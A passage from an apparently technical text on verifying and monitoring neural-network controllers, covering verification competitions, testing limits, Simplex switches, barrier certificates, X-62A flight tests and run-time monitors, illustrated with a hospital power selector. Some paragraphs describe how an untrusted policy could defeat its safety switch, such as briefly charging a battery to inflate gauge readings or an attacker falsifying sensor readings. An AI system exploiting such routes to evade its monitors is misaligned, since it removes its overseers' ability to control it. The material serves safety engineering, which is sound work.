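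In larger networks, the verifier works through the layers in order, using the bounds on each layer's outputs as the input ranges for the next. A network with k neurons can have up to $2^k$ cases, and no known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest problems. Practical verifiers rely on bounds tight enough to settle most cases without splitting them further. They can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. In the example, dividing the range of charge into six equal strips brings even the simple bound down to 1.17 in each strip.

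### Why tests cover so little of a network

The simplified selector from the discussion of exhaustive testing had 32 input combinations, whereas a policy that reads 20 measurements of 16 bits each has $2^{320}$, or about $2 \times 10^{96}$.

If fixed logic read the same 20 measurements, a tester could look up its thresholds, such as 85% voltage or 50 kWh, and try values on both sides of each one, because the logic does the same thing everywhere in between. In a network, every neuron adds a boundary that can depend on all the inputs at once, and no document lists these boundaries.

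Structural coverage doesn't help much either. A typical network program runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute every line. Testers can count neurons instead of lines, but this is also easy to satisfy. In the faulty version of the two-neuron network, with a grid score of 0.9, a test at p = 0.8 and c = 0.5 turns both neurons on, and a test at p = 0.2 and c = 0.5 turns both off. The network selects the grid and passes both times, so the tests achieve full neuron coverage without revealing that the network violates the rule at the maximum price. Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that neural coverage provides limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

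### What verifiers can handle

The best-known test problem for verifiers is a version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in which 45 neural networks choose the turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes as input five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. A hospital selector would need something similar. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original study, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

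Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The main track of the competition had 3,373 checks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, using linear bounds and case splitting on a graphics processor. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

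| Network's task | Parameters | Checks settled | Time limit per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 116 s |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 s |
| Planning power flow in an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 | 10 min on average |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 100 s |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 100 s |
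| Classifying large images (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 20 min on average |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The largest network posed no difficulty, partly because some of its properties allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers were far smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The first and third rows are the most relevant to the hospital, and both suggest that a selector with a few hundred neurons can readily be verified.

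### Whether to believe the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain errors. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 of these penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

The penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and false proofs are harder to catch. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full points. But the benchmark is a weak test for false proofs because its designers had removed most of the properties with counterexamples.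 ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere, so its result might be an advance or an error.

Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as the Rocq proof checker does for the aircraft voter. Until then, a hospital could run two verifiers that share little code and treat a property as proved only if both report that it holds.

Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the installed network rounds every result. If the grid's score is only 0.0000001 higher than the battery's in the proof, the order could be reversed in operation. Engineers can allow for this by using the verifier to prove a margin, for example that the grid's score is always at least 0.01 higher.

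### From one decision to many

A verifier can check "select the grid when it is valid" one decision at a time. To check "while the grid is up, the battery never holds less than 100 kWh", it must follow the plant over time, because each decision changes the charge that the next one starts from. This is called *closed-loop* verification, and it requires a model of the battery as well as the policy network.

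The usual method starts with the set of all possible initial states, bounds the actions that the policy could take in them, computes the set of states that could follow, and repeats. Errors can build up quickly. Suppose the policy makes a decision every 15 minutes. With c now in kilowatt-hours, it sells energy at 2(c − 150) kW when the charge is above 150 kWh and sells nothing otherwise. After one decision, the charge is

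$$c - 0.25 \cdot 2(c - 150) = 0.5c + 75$$

A charge that starts between 150 and 250 kWh therefore ends between 150 and 200. A verifier that bounds charge and sales separately combines the lowest charge, 150 kWh, with the highest sale, 50 kWh, and reports that the charge could fall to 100, then to 50 after a second decision. Neither can happen, because the policy makes its largest sale only when the battery is full. Tools that track how the action depends on the state reduce this error but don't always remove it.

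*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop problems. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they were much smaller than many networks that verifiers can check in isolation. On one of the easier problems, three tools took between 0.5 and 3.2 seconds to prove that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. One tool took 33 seconds to prove that a small drone reaches a set height and stays there, another took 58 minutes, and a third couldn't find a proof.

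Two of the problems remain open. In one, no tool could prove that a spacecraft keeps within its speed limit for 40 seconds of docking, although it appears to in simulations. In the other, a cart must balance a pole for ten seconds, and the tool CORA succeeded only after the range of each of the four starting values was cut to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how often the controller makes a decision, which is every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in total. If the hospital's selector decided every 0.1 seconds, it would make 3,600 decisions in the six minutes that the battery takes to fall from 100 to 50 kWh.

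A proof about a controller also applies only to the update rate it assumes. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range on time if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which assumes continuous updates, found that the same controller misses the target.

Designers can make a policy easier to verify by training it on whole sets of possible states instead of single ones. In a task where a robot had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a normally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify a network of the same size trained on sets.

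Some properties can be verified for unlimited time with a query about a single step. If the charge is at least 150 kWh, then 0.5c + 75 is also at least 150, so one decision by the example policy can't take the charge below 150. Every later decision starts from the same condition, so the limit always holds as long as the battery behaves like the model. The neural network competition included 12 queries of this kind for systems with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all of them, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. The hard part is finding a suitable condition. A limit on charge is easy to guess, but a condition that also involves engine temperature, fuel and load may not be.

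### What memory adds

Because of hysteresis, the correct choice depends partly on the source already in use. If the network receives the identity of that source as an ordinary input, the verifier can run one query for each possible current source.

VerticalCAS, a second collision-avoidance system, also uses memory. It has nine small networks, one for each possible advisory, and the last advisory determines which network runs next. To verify the system over time, a tool must track the advisory as well as the aircraft's altitude and climb rate. Two of the four tools in the closed-loop competition needed custom programs to do this. The result also depended on which of the permitted accelerations the pilot chose. From one starting climb rate, the aircraft stayed safe if the pilot always chose the middle one, but not if the pilot always chose the worst.

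Some networks store memory as internal numbers that they update at every step. A check over every input then has to cover every combination of those numbers, most of which never occur in operation. The verifier may therefore report counterexamples that can't happen, and to rule them out it has to follow the network over time. A designer can avoid this problem by storing the source in use, the timers and the latch in ordinary variables outside the network.

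### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Engineers can also translate the policy into something easier to check. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, where each path ends in an action. A common way to extract one from a network has four steps:

1. Run the network in simulation, and record each input and the source it selects.
2. Fit a tree to the record. A program picks the question that best separates the selections, then does the same within each branch.
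3. Run the tree in simulation, and record what the network would have selected in every state that the tree reaches. The tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visited.
4. Add these records to the first set, fit the tree again, and repeat until the two agree often enough.

Checking the priority order is then simple. For each path that ends in the battery or the diesel, a program runs a short test to see whether any input with a valid grid could follow it. If one path reads "grid valid, price above 0.95, select battery", an engineer can see the error and correct it by hand. Structural coverage is also useful again, because the tree consists of explicit decisions.

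Decision trees handle relationships between inputs poorly. Whether the charge will last 15 minutes depends on charge and load together, and a tree that tests one measurement at a time needs many tests to approximate that relationship.

The proof applies to the tree, not the network, so it covers the installed system only if the tree replaces the network. If the two agree on 99.9% of decisions and the selector decides once a second, they will still disagree about 86 times a day, and any of those disagreements could violate the priority order. An engineer could try to prove that the two always agree, but this requires a query about the network for every path in the tree, which brings back the problem the tree was meant to avoid.

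### Counting trials without a failure

For a policy that no verifier can handle, testers can at least estimate how often it fails. The calculation for the diesel's monthly start tests works for any number n of independent trials. If q is the probability that a trial fails, the 95% upper bound on q after n trials without a failure is:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

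Three thousand simulated outages without a failure support a claim that the policy fails in fewer than one in a thousand outages. A claim of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure, which would take 35 days on one computer at one second per trial.

The bound is valid only if the trials resemble real operation, and even then it can allow a serious fault. Suppose the policy wrongly selects the battery at very high prices, which occur in one hour out of 2,000. A thousand trials at randomly chosen hours have a 61% chance of missing every such hour. A verifier that could handle the network would find the fault even if such prices had never occurred.

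Retraining resets the trial count to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different set of weights. A proof also has to be repeated, but this may take only minutes for a small network, whereas years of service can't be rerun. This is a strong argument for direct verification if the supplier retrains the policy every month.

Testing many versions and delivering one that passes also weakens the evidence from the trials. A policy that fails in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 trials. If the supplier trains ten such policies, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass, so the delivered policy's clean record means very little. The chosen version needs a new set of trials.

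Trials of the old network can still count if a verifier proves that the new network makes the same decision for every input. Such a proof needs queries about several networks at once, which the competition's new file format allows. Full equivalence is usually too much to expect, because retraining is meant to change some decisions. The hospital could instead require agreement only when the grid is invalid. But a retrained policy that sells more energy would begin each outage with less charge, so trials that started with a fuller battery would no longer represent real outages.

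### Policies built from foundation models

Some vehicles and robots now use *foundation models*, which are large general-purpose networks, such as those that process language and images. Direct verification is much harder for these models, which can have billions of parameters. The transformers in the competition had at most three layers because their designers deliberately kept them small, and the winner still left 77 of the 200 checks unsettled. The query is also hard to write because nobody can define "a pedestrian is crossing" as a set of pixel values.

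In an agenda that grew out of a research seminar, Zheng and colleagues treat both scale and specification as severe obstacles. They recommend that foundation models assist with control rather than directly control the system. A model might turn camera images into an explicit list of objects, positions and uncertainties, which conventional software then uses to make decisions. The model should be able to report "unknown" when its evidence is poor, and formal proofs should concentrate on the parts that people can specify exactly. These proposals are reasoned but not based on experimental results. The proofs also assume that the list of objects is correct, so if the model misses a pedestrian, the software can satisfy its proof and still act as if the road were empty.

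In the hospital, a language model could read the generator's maintenance log and report "fit", "unfit" or "unknown" to the fixed selector. A verifier could check the selector's behavior for all three answers, but not whether a report of "fit" was true.

### When direct verification is worth the effort

For a selector with a few hundred neurons, direct verification is practical and gives far stronger evidence than testing. It covers every input in the specified set, returns an input that breaks the rule when the rule fails, and can be repeated after each retraining.

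For a strict priority order, however, a network that passed every query would make the same choices as the hospital's table, so the hospital could run the table instead. Verification is more useful where the rules leave the policy some freedom, as in energy trading. A proof that the trading policy never sells below 150 kWh would not determine what it does above that level. A shield could enforce the same limit with a single comparison, but it would only block bad decisions during operation, while verification would reveal them before installation. Both checks take little compute for a network of this size, and a shield would still help if someone installed the wrong version of the weights.

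Neither check can detect a false measurement, such as the height of −8 feet on Turkish Airlines flight 1951.

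## A verified switch around an unverified policy

The Simplex architecture avoids the limits of direct verification by leaving the policy unverified. The policy controls the plant only while a simpler controller could still take over safely, and a switch hands over control while that is still possible. Engineers first used the architecture to upgrade control software on running systems, according to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025).

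### The safety argument

The argument rests on five premises:

1. In one decision period, the plant can move only a limited distance from its present state, and the designer knows the limit for every command the policy could send.
2. From any state in the recoverable set, the fallback keeps the plant safe and inside the set.
3. The switch's estimate of the plant's state is never wrong by more than a stated error.
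4. The switch acts in time.
5. The policy cannot affect the switch, the fallback or the sensors they use.

At the start of each period, the policy proposes a command. The switch computes every state the plant might be in, given the error in the estimate, and every state it could reach from there during the period. It passes the command on only if all those states are safe and the plant is guaranteed to end the period in the recoverable set. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

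Let $R$ be the recoverable set and $x_k$ the true state at the start of period k. Suppose $x_k$ is in $R$. If the switch passes the policy's command on, its check covered the true state, so the plant stays safe and $x_{k+1}$ is in $R$. If the fallback acts instead, the second premise gives the same result. In both cases

$$x_k \in R \;\Rightarrow\; x_{k+1} \in R$$

and a plant that starts in $R$ therefore stays safe in every later period.

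The proof doesn't depend on how the policy makes decisions. It would hold for a policy that chose commands at random, and it still holds after the supplier retrains the network. But it doesn't show that the policy is useful, because it would also hold for a switch that always chose the fallback.

### The least charge the battery may hold

In the hospital, whether a state is recoverable depends on the battery's charge E and on the number of seconds r until the diesel generator could take the load. A 500 kW load uses 500/3600 = 0.139 kWh per second, so a state is recoverable if

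$$E \;\ge\; 0.139\,r$$

We assume for now that a stopped engine takes 10 seconds to start, so the battery needs 1.39 kWh when the fallback orders the start.

The switch has to step in before the charge is that low. Suppose it checks the plant once a second and the grid fails just after a check. The battery takes the load at once, but up to 1 second passes before the next check, and the switch needs another second to confirm the failure and order the start. The battery must therefore hold

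$$\frac{(1 + 1 + 10)\ \text{s} \times 500\ \text{kW}}{3600\ \text{s/h}} = 1.67\ \text{kWh}$$

when the grid fails. If the first start attempt might fail and a second would take 30 seconds more, the total is 42 seconds and the battery needs 5.83 kWh.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these figures. The next table shows what happens if the switch enforces 1.67 kWh and one assumption is wrong.

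| What is different | Battery empty after | Generator ready after | Time without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 s | 12 s | None |
| The engine takes 15 s to start | 12 s | 17 s | 5 s |
| The first start attempt fails | 12 s | 42 s | 30 s |
| The load is 600 kW | 10 s | 12 s | 2 s |
| The gauge reads 1 kWh too high | 4.8 s | 12 s | 7.2 s |

The hospital's priority rule uses a start time of fifteen seconds for this engine, so the second row is a realistic case. The software does everything the proof requires of it, but it treated an unrecoverable state as recoverable, so the second premise is false and the theorem no longer applies. Someone has to time the engine to find the error, preferably on a cold morning, because a code review would not reveal it.

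The last row matters because a gauge accurate to 1% of the battery's 250 kWh can be wrong by 2.5 kWh, which is more than the calculated threshold. The switch would therefore have to act at a reading of 4.17 kWh, or 8.33 kWh to allow for a second start attempt. The hospital's priority table starts the diesel at 100 kWh, about 60 times the calculated threshold, which leaves room for several such errors.

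### Where the premises can fail

The limit on the plant's movement comes from a model, and real plants differ from their models. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to control the voltage of a solar inverter. They derived the switch from a simplified model and tested it on RTDS, a detailed power-system simulator. The two models' voltages differed by at most 0.08% with only the solar panels connected, and by up to 0.21% with a battery and a diesel generator as well. The proof assumed no difference, so strictly speaking it did not cover the simulator. The later *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* accounts for such differences by including a bound on the model's error. That bound still has to be established, and comparing two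 models can't reveal effects that both leave out.

Many designs assume the second premise without verifying it. Maderbacher and colleagues criticize earlier work for assuming a verified fallback and a correct switch, because a design that skips the verification loses the guarantee. Engineers can verify a software fallback by proving it correct in advance or by checking each of its plans during operation, but neither method ensures that physical equipment, such as a diesel engine, will start.

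*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the controllers can observe the plant's full state, and notes that reconstructing it from past measurements is error-prone. A margin like the one for the battery gauge deals with errors of known size, but if a neural network estimates the state from camera images, nobody may know how large its errors can be. Running several copies of the network gives limited protection, because learned components often share the same faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). If the policy and the switch rely on the same network to detect pedestrians, both will miss any pedestrian that the network misses. Different algorithms or different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together.

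Delays matter less when the switch is close to the plant. In the microgrid tests, the neural network ran on a computer off campus. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control period, so every command arrived one period late. The switch ran inside the simulator, where it could compare each late command with the current state. The delay could therefore reduce the policy's performance but not the plant's safety. If the switch had also been off campus, the fourth premise would have failed.

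The fifth premise requires more than separate wiring. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues suggest running untrusted controllers on their own hardware, so they can't crash an operating system shared with the switch, and setting a time limit in case one enters an infinite loop. But separate computers wouldn't stop a policy from influencing the switch through the plant, for example by charging the battery briefly before each sale to raise the gauge's reading. The stated error in the third premise must therefore cover every state the policy could bring about, including those that are rare in normal use.

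Damare and colleagues tested their switch against *adversarial inputs*, which are small changes to a network's input chosen to make it fail. They searched from 100,000 starting states for each of three microgrid layouts and found 8, 6 and 5 cases in which the network alone violated the voltage limit. The switch prevented the violation in every case. The cases appear to be real starting states of the microgrid, which the switch could read correctly. An attacker who also falsified the switch's readings would break both the third and fifth premises.

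### Computing the switching condition

A single inequality describes the recoverable set for the hospital. Most plants need more elaborate methods, which differ in how much they compute while the plant is running.

Designers can do most of the verification beforehand by finding a **barrier certificate**, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and that the fallback can never take from positive to negative. In the hospital, $h = E - 0.139\,r$ works. While the fallback starts the engine, the charge E falls by 0.139 kWh and r falls by 1 each second, so h doesn't change. If the policy runs the theatres from the battery without starting the engine, h falls by 0.139 each second, and the switch has to act while h is still positive.

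In the microgrid, Damare and colleagues estimate h one period ahead from its present value and rates of change:

$$\hat{h}(x,u) = h(x) + \eta\,\dot{h}(x,u) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\ddot{h}(x,u) + \dots$$

Here u is the proposed command, η is the length of the period, and the dots over h mark its first and second time derivatives. The estimate $\hat{h}$ stops after a few terms, and $\lambda(u)$ is the largest error this could cause within the plant's permitted operating range. The switch hands control to the fallback if $\hat{h} - \lambda \le 0$, or if the plant might leave that range before the next decision.

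To see how early the switch acted, they tested it with a controller that steadily raised the voltage. On average the switch took over after 127.4 periods, only about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed its limit at 130.2 periods. Finding h is the hard part. One of their two methods works only for plants described by polynomial equations. The other trains a neural network to serve as h, and they must then verify that network. The 2022 version also couldn't handle a battery that switches between charging and discharging during a run, as the hospital's battery does every day. The later version extends the method to systems with several such modes.

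**Online reachability** leaves more of the computation until operation, because the switch recalculates the reachable states at each decision. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a concrete basis for switching if the calculation can finish in the time available. Mehmood and colleagues calculated the reachable states over a whole planned manoeuvre in about 2 milliseconds for seven simulated robots with simple linear dynamics and 28 state variables in total. They consider reachability currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

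**Stored backup plans** remove the need to prove the fallback correct. In Black-Box Simplex, both controllers can be unverified, and each decision has five steps:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The fallback plans a series of commands that begins with the policy's command and ends in a condition that can last, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. A trusted checker predicts the outcome of the whole series.
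4. If the series is safe, the checker stores it in place of the old plan. If it isn't, or the check takes too long, the checker keeps the old plan.
5. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan.

The rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command runs, and the checker replaces a plan only with another safe one. So if the plant starts with a safe plan, it always has one. Safety therefore depends on the checker and its model of the plant rather than on the fallback. A checker that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy stays in control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

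They tested the method on simulated F-16s that fly towards one another across a circle. The fallback used neural networks derived from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which were meant mainly for encounters between two aircraft. In a run with three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the checker, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, against a required 1,500. In a run with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The checker let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so they could stay closer to their intended routes.

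With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. A margin of six inches is enough only if the checker predicts the flights perfectly, and in these tests it used a deterministic model with no wind or sensor error. The checker was also slow. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so predicting one minute of flight for all 15 in turn would take about 16 seconds, but a new decision is due every two seconds. Faster code or parallel processors might solve this. Without them, the checker would often run out of time and the aircraft would continue on their old plans, which would be safe but would leave the policy with little control.

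**Proofs on demand** start with a small recoverable set and enlarge it when the policy's commands would lead outside it. Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity that must stay between −3 and 8. The initial proof covers −1 to 2. When the policy's command would move the quantity to 4, the program confirms that the fallback could recover from there and adds the new states to the set. At 6 the existing fallback would overshoot the limit, so the program searches for a short series of commands that leads back to the known set. It finds one and adds it to the fallback.

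They also simulated a racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car needed many new proofs on the first lap and fewer later, because it kept returning to states that the program had already covered. Trying to prove larger regions at once reduced the number of successful extensions from 2,945 to 803, but more attempts failed, so the fallback had to act more often. Repairing the fallback was much slower, taking 4 hours for ten laps of one circuit and 18 hours for the other, so the researchers recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

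| Method | Test system | How often the fallback acted | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate (Damare and colleagues) | Microgrid with a neural controller | Never in 100 ordinary runs per layout | A formula with 41 to 92 terms every 3.2 ms |
| Stored backup plans (Mehmood and colleagues) | 12 robots crossing a circle | 10 rejected plans in one run | 1.5 to 2 ms per check, measured with seven robots |
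| Proofs on demand (Maderbacher and colleagues) | Racing car | 123 to 268 of 15,000 decisions | 20 minutes beforehand, 10 ms per check, under 1 s per new proof |

The intervention rates reflect the controllers more than the methods. The microgrid's network was well trained, while the researchers deliberately limited the robots' controllers to cause errors. The racing car used a conventional steering program rather than a learned policy, although the method treats either as a black box.

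The barrier is the obvious choice for the hospital because it requires one multiplication and one subtraction per decision. Stored plans suit plants that have a good simulator but whose recoverable set nobody can write down.

### NASA's machine-checked version

The Simplex argument is short, but it is easy to get its details wrong when a monitor checks the plant only at intervals. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved a general version with the proof checker PVS and describe it in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*. Let S be the safety property, M the condition that the monitor checks, and G the condition that the fallback needs when it takes over. The user has to prove three statements about a particular plant:

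1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. If the plant is safe and the policy runs until at most one sampling interval after the last successful check, S still holds. If M no longer holds by then, G does.
3. If the fallback starts with G true, S stays true for as long as the fallback runs.

The framework then guarantees that the whole system always satisfies S. In the hospital, S means that the theatres have power. M could require at least 1.67 kWh of battery charge, and G would require at least 1.39 kWh. The second statement holds because the battery loses at most 0.28 kWh in the two seconds before the fallback takes over.

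The policy can remain a black box, but not an unlimited one. In the first example, a vehicle drives towards a wall under an unknown controller, and the proof needs a maximum for its acceleration. Slagel, White and colleagues went on to apply the framework to three drone examples in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. One drone follows another and must not come too close. While working on the proof, they discovered that it succeeds only if the time between checks is at most

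$$\tau \le \frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{A}$$

where $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest speeds and A is the braking rate. For speeds between 5 and 20 metres per second and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the limit is 5 seconds. A designer who had picked the sampling rate by habit might never have known that such a limit existed.

The user of the framework must model the plant, choose the three conditions, prove the three statements, and show that the installed sensors, software and actuators behave like the model. The monitor in the examples reads the true position and speed, so M must include an extra margin for any measurement error. The researchers explicitly set aside the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry, and their examples have only one or two dimensions.

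### Flights of the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight-control software. Machine-learning agents have flown it, including in practice dogfights. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says the tests began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose encounters with a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

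Safety pilots on board could disengage the agents independently, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they did not have to. The aircraft also has conventional "safety trips". According to the trade publication The Air Current, these monitor more than 200 limits, date from the late 1990s, and did not change when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft for machine learning. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural network flight controller, treats the trips as a second run-time assurance switch that backs up the one under test. The plan included testing the switch under test with a scripted controller, which lets engineers trigger an intervention on purpose.

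This is the Simplex arrangement in flight, with a pilot as an additional fallback. The public accounts don't include a proof that the trips act early enough from every state, or figures for how often they acted. A record with no pilot interventions also provides little evidence about whether an intervention would have worked. After the first flights, DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, acknowledged that some of the agents' behaviour differed from the simulations. The agency had expected differences, but they are a warning for any switch whose recoverable set comes from a simulator.

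*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of the same aircraft between 9 and 20 September 2024 with a safety filter built on *control barrier functions*, which are barrier certificates adapted to choosing commands. The filter blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. If those were 14 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 19%.

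The pilot in those flights was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related filter to protect a neural network controller, but only in simulations of the X-62A. The flight evidence therefore covers learned agents with conventional limits, and a human pilot with a barrier-based filter, but not yet a learned agent with a barrier-based filter.

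### Giving control back

Early Simplex designs disabled the untrusted controller after an intervention until someone re-enabled it, much like the latch on the hospital's diesel. One bad command could then lose the hospital weeks of savings. Phan and colleagues instead let the switch return control to the policy automatically, using either of two tests. The first simulates the policy for a number of steps and passes if the switch would not have to intervene again. The second passes once the plant is far enough from the states in which the switch intervenes.

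A poor return rule can't make the plant unsafe, because the switch checks the first command after the return like any other. But the rule can make the system switch back and forth. In a test by Maderbacher and colleagues, an untrusted controller kept pouring water into two connected tanks, and the switch eventually alternated rapidly between the two controllers with the tanks nearly full. No tank overflowed, but switching that fast would wear out a real valve. Hysteresis in the return rule makes the switching less frequent, as it does for the hospital's power supplies.

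The policy can also learn from its mistakes before it gets control back. In Neural Simplex, the fallback runs the plant while a program simulates what the policy would have done and retrains the policy, with a large penalty for every command the switch would have rejected. The penalty seems to be essential. In a separate test on an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some policies on the safe commands that replaced their own bad ones. Those policies issued at least one unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while policies trained with the penalty issued none.

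They also tested retraining on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The switch intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining steps. They then ran the old and new policies without the switch from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because few of them involved difficult situations. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller with other layouts.

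Retraining the policy in service doesn't weaken the safety argument, but trials of the old policy may no longer show how much the new one saves or how often the switch will intervene.

### How often the system may switch

Control theory has a standard condition for how often a system may switch among several stable controllers. Suppose each controller has a *Lyapunov function* V, a measure of the plant's distance from its target that shrinks at rate λ while that controller is in charge. Each controller measures the distance differently, so at a switch the value can jump by a factor of up to μ. After N switches in t seconds,

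$$V(t) \le \mu^{N} e^{-\lambda t}\, V(0)$$

If the system switches once every $\tau_a$ seconds on average, then N is about $t/\tau_a$, and the bound shrinks over time only if

$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \mu}{\lambda}$$

This is the *average dwell-time* condition. For μ = 2 and λ = 0.5 per second, the system must stay with each controller for more than 1.39 seconds on average. After ten switches, the bound is 6.9 times its initial value if the system switches every second, and about 5% of its initial value if it switches every two seconds.

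The condition doesn't directly apply to a learned policy, because usually nobody has found a Lyapunov function for it. While the policy is in charge, V may grow, so there is no λ to put into the formula. A designer who knows that V grows at a rate of at most g under the policy can adapt the calculation. If each cycle consists of $T_p$ seconds on the policy, $T_f$ on the fallback and two switches, the bound shrinks when

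$$T_f > \frac{g\,T_p + 2\ln\mu}{\lambda}$$

With g = 0.1 per second and the same μ and λ, one minute on the policy requires almost 15 seconds on the fallback. But g has to account for the worst commands the policy could send, and a realistic value may be large enough that the fallback would have to run most of the time.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by applying switched-systems theory only to the loop under their certified fallback controllers, which can safely hand over to one another. The learned policy, which drives a mobile robot along a path, is not part of that analysis, and the recoverable set limits what it can do.

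The hospital doesn't need the dwell-time condition for safety because, by the Simplex argument, the charge stays high enough however often the system switches. A minimum time still helps protect the engine. The hospital could keep the fallback in control for at least ten minutes, about as long as the diesel needs to cool, and until the battery holds more than 100 kWh. As with the power supplies, no minimum time may delay a switch to the fallback.

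## Judging at run time whether to trust the policy

A Simplex switch checks only whether the fallback could still recover the plant, so it lets through foolish commands that leave recovery possible. It also depends on a plant model and known bounds on sensor error. Where these are missing, or where a bad decision is expensive but not dangerous, designers add a monitor that estimates whether the policy can currently be trusted.

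### Three questions a monitor can answer

A monitor can check whether the plant is near an unsafe state, whether the policy's input is unlike its training data, or whether the policy's output is likely to be wrong. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Late in a long outage, the system is near an unsafe state. The battery is down to 60 kWh and the diesel generator is about to take over. The policy was trained on thousands of similar simulated outages, and it correctly does not use the remaining charge.

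On a windy Sunday, the electricity price falls below zero for the first time, so the input is unlike any day in the policy's training data. The battery holds 200 kWh, and the policy charges it. This is the right choice because the hospital is being paid to take the energy.

**Wrong output.** With 240 kWh in the battery, the policy sells 50 kWh one hour before the evening price peak. The situation is familiar and nobody is at risk, but the hospital loses money by selling early.

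Designers usually care most about wrong outputs, but nobody knows the right output during operation. Many monitors therefore measure unfamiliarity instead and treat it as a sign of error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, argue for distinguishing unfamiliarity from error. They reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for monitors that examine only the input. A strange signal inside the network could come from a strange input or from the network processing a normal one incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish these causes.

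### How the monitors work

**Physical limit checks** compare measurements with fixed limits, such as the 150 kWh below which the hospital's shield forbids sales. They are easy to verify, and an alarm means that a measurement has crossed its limit. They can't detect a poor decision that stays within the limits.

**Disagreement among models** requires several networks, trained for the same task from different random starting points. They tend to agree where training data was plentiful and to differ where it was thin. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes a way to turn that spread into a choice between a policy and its fallback. A set of models predicts how well the policy will perform, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the system calculates a lower bound:

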